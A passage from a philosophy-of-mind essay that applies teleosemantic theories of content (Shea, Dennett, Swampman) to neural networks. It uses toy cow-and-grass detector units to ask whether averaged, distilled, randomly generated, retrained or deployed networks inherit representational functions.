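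Averaging is closer to having two parents. The unit with weights of 5 and 1 and the unit with weights of 3 and −1 both learned to detect cows, so it is reasonable to say that their average inherits that function, as a child's heart has the function that both parents' hearts had. But suppose an engineer averages a cow detector with weights of 4 and 0 and a grass detector with weights of 0 and 4. The resulting unit has weights of 2 and 2, and its output is 0.88 for a cow on grass, 0.5 for a cow or grass alone, and 0.12 for neither. No past success explains the output of 0.5 for grass alone, because neither parent produced it. If the engineer then compares many averages and keeps this one for its results, that selection may give it a function that neither parent had.

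### Does a student inherit its teacher's contents?

Distillation copies behaviour instead of weights. According to *Circuit Distillation* (2025), the prevailing method trains a smaller student network to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs. The student may therefore reach the same answers in a different way, as the two-input unit illustrates.

On the mixed set, a student that matches the teacher's outputs exactly must have the teacher's weights, 4 and 0, because pictures of cows off grass and grass without cows separate the effects of the two inputs. On the confounded set, the teacher's only outputs are 0.88 for cows on grass and 0.12 for pictures of neither, and any two weights that add up to 4 produce them. A student whose weights both start at zero ends with weights of 2 and 2, since each training step changes both equally.

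| Picture | Teacher | Student trained on the confounded set |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cow off grass | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Grass without cow | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A student can match its teacher on every training picture without acquiring the state that produced the teacher's answers. Its weights are also identical to those obtained by averaging a cow detector and a grass detector, although the student and the averaged network share no history.

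Experiments on larger models are consistent with this. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that matching a teacher's outputs restored a damaged student's abilities, whereas matching the geometry of the teacher's internal states did not, even when the measured similarity approached its maximum. Similar internal states are therefore poor evidence that a student has inherited the function those states served in the teacher. *Circuit Distillation* instead aligned particular circuits in the student with the corresponding circuits in the teacher, and these students outperformed students trained on outputs alone.

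Students can also pick up a teacher's habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 attempts at programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by a smaller model that had learned from its records. The student used the teacher's full vocabulary of actions. But the student's successful attempts shared 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed ones shared 0.193, which is very weak evidence that resembling the teacher helped. Sharing a vocabulary of actions does not establish what the states behind those actions represent.

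A student network with exactly its teacher's weights might still represent different things from its teacher, because its training rewarded something else. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* takes a standard from Shea by which success for a network is whatever outcome its training reinforced. For the student, that outcome was agreement with the teacher, including the teacher's errors.

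The original cow unit fired on 510 pictures in the mixed set, 20 of which were empty meadows. Suppose engineers label those 510 pictures 1 and the rest 0, then train a student network that matches every label.

| Candidate content | Teacher's successes with the candidate absent | Student's successes with the candidate absent |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0 of 490 | 20 of 510 |
| Grass | 15 of 490 | 15 of 510 |
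| Cow or grass | 0 of 490 | 0 of 510 |

A cow was present in all of the teacher's successes. The condition "cow or grass" was also met in all of them, but it was met in the 20 failures too, none of which contained a cow. Those 20 cases count as successes for the student, so "cow or grass" fits the student's record better than "cow" does. The student's response to an empty meadow may therefore be accurate, even though the teacher's identical response was an error.

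A defender of inheritance could trace the explanation further back, because cows explain most of the teacher's firings, which in turn explain the student's. This works well for the 490 pictures with cows. For the other 20, an error in the teacher explains the student's firing. The student's own training rewarded it for reproducing that error, so it is hard to see why the student should inherit the standard that makes the teacher's response an error.

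### Chance and search

A chance duplicate of the two-input unit is easy to produce. If a computer stores each of the unit's three numbers in one byte, there are 256³, or 16,777,216, possible settings, and a program that picks settings at random will hit any particular one about once in 16.8 million tries. A chance duplicate of a large network, like Swampman, is possible in principle but extremely unlikely.

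Whether a randomly generated network was selected matters more than how unlikely it was. Suppose a program generates a network's weights at random, tests each setting on labelled pictures, and keeps the first one with a low enough loss. The weights still come from chance, but the test eliminated millions of rivals. This procedure should fit a strict theory of selection better than gradient descent does, because gradient descent never chooses between competing settings. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* makes a related point about the message "1+1=2" appearing by accident in drifting gas. If someone found the message by searching all of space and time for it, the search could count as the process that optimised it.

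Shea's concession about Swampman does not apply to the chance unit if nobody tests it. Swampman soon acquires a relevant past because he learns and has to stay alive. A network with fixed weights learns nothing from its outputs, and Shea's rule about contributing to a system's own persistence applies only to organisms. The untested unit could classify cows correctly for years without any of its outputs helping to explain its weights.

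### New uses for old networks

In the last of the seven histories, engineers retrain a grass detector to detect cows. Pictures of cows on grass and pictures with neither barely change the weights, because the old weights already give the right outputs for them. Nearly all of the change comes from the 50 other pictures. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the cow weight from 0 to about 0.02 and lowers the grass weight from 4 to about 3.98. The two are equal after about 140 steps, and then the cow weight slowly approaches 4.

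No single step replaces the old function with the new one. Before the new training began, the network responded to grass because of its earlier training. Halfway through, both histories help explain the weights. By the end, the old training no longer explains much, because starting from zero would have led to the same weights. A theory that requires one definite content at every moment has to choose a cutoff somewhere in between. Bergman accepts indeterminate content in simple cases such as the frog's, and it would make sense to accept it during this transition too.

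Biologists face a similar question about organs whose use has changed. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection shaped for flight, but flight is not their function now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "modern history" theories avoid assigning them that old function by counting only recent selection. For a retrained network, this means that later training takes priority over earlier training in determining what a circuit represents, provided the later training made or preserved that circuit. Circuits that later training left untouched are harder to classify, because the network's new task may depend on them even though training for that task didn't shape them.

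Dennett's machine raises the question without any retraining. Suppose a farmer uses a cow detector with frozen weights on a herd of water buffalo, which also set its cow input to 1. If she chose it by testing several detectors on pictures of her herd, she selected it for responding to buffalo, so on Dennett's view its first response on her farm is correct. If it came with a second-hand camera, it is still a cow detector making useful mistakes, at least until she notices and decides to keep it. On this view, her decision changes the content of a state inside the camera without changing anything in the network. That may be hard to accept for someone who wants content to help explain what the network does.

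Deployment can involve selection if a model has rivals, but merely staying in use is not selection. A model may keep running because nobody remembers the password needed to shut it down, just as a hose may keep leaking because everyone who approaches it passes out. Suppose instead that 300 farms use three frozen detectors, 100 farms each, and every year the farms with bad counts switch to a more successful neighbour's detector. If one detector spreads to 200 farms because it counts correctly, its success explains why there are now twice as many copies, even though none of its weights has changed. That seems to be selection of the whole model. It would give a particular unit a function only if that unit helped the detector outperform its rivals, which a cow unit shared by all three detectors would not have done.

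Once the other two detectors have disappeared, selection has no variation to act on. Biologists recognise *maintenance selection*, in which a trait shared by the whole population persists because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. The nearest equivalent would be a farm service that regularly tests its copies and replaces corrupted ones. Peter Schwartz suggests that when there is no variation, a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. This would let a frozen model keep a function it got from training or from competition, but it would not give one to the chance unit, which had no function to keep.
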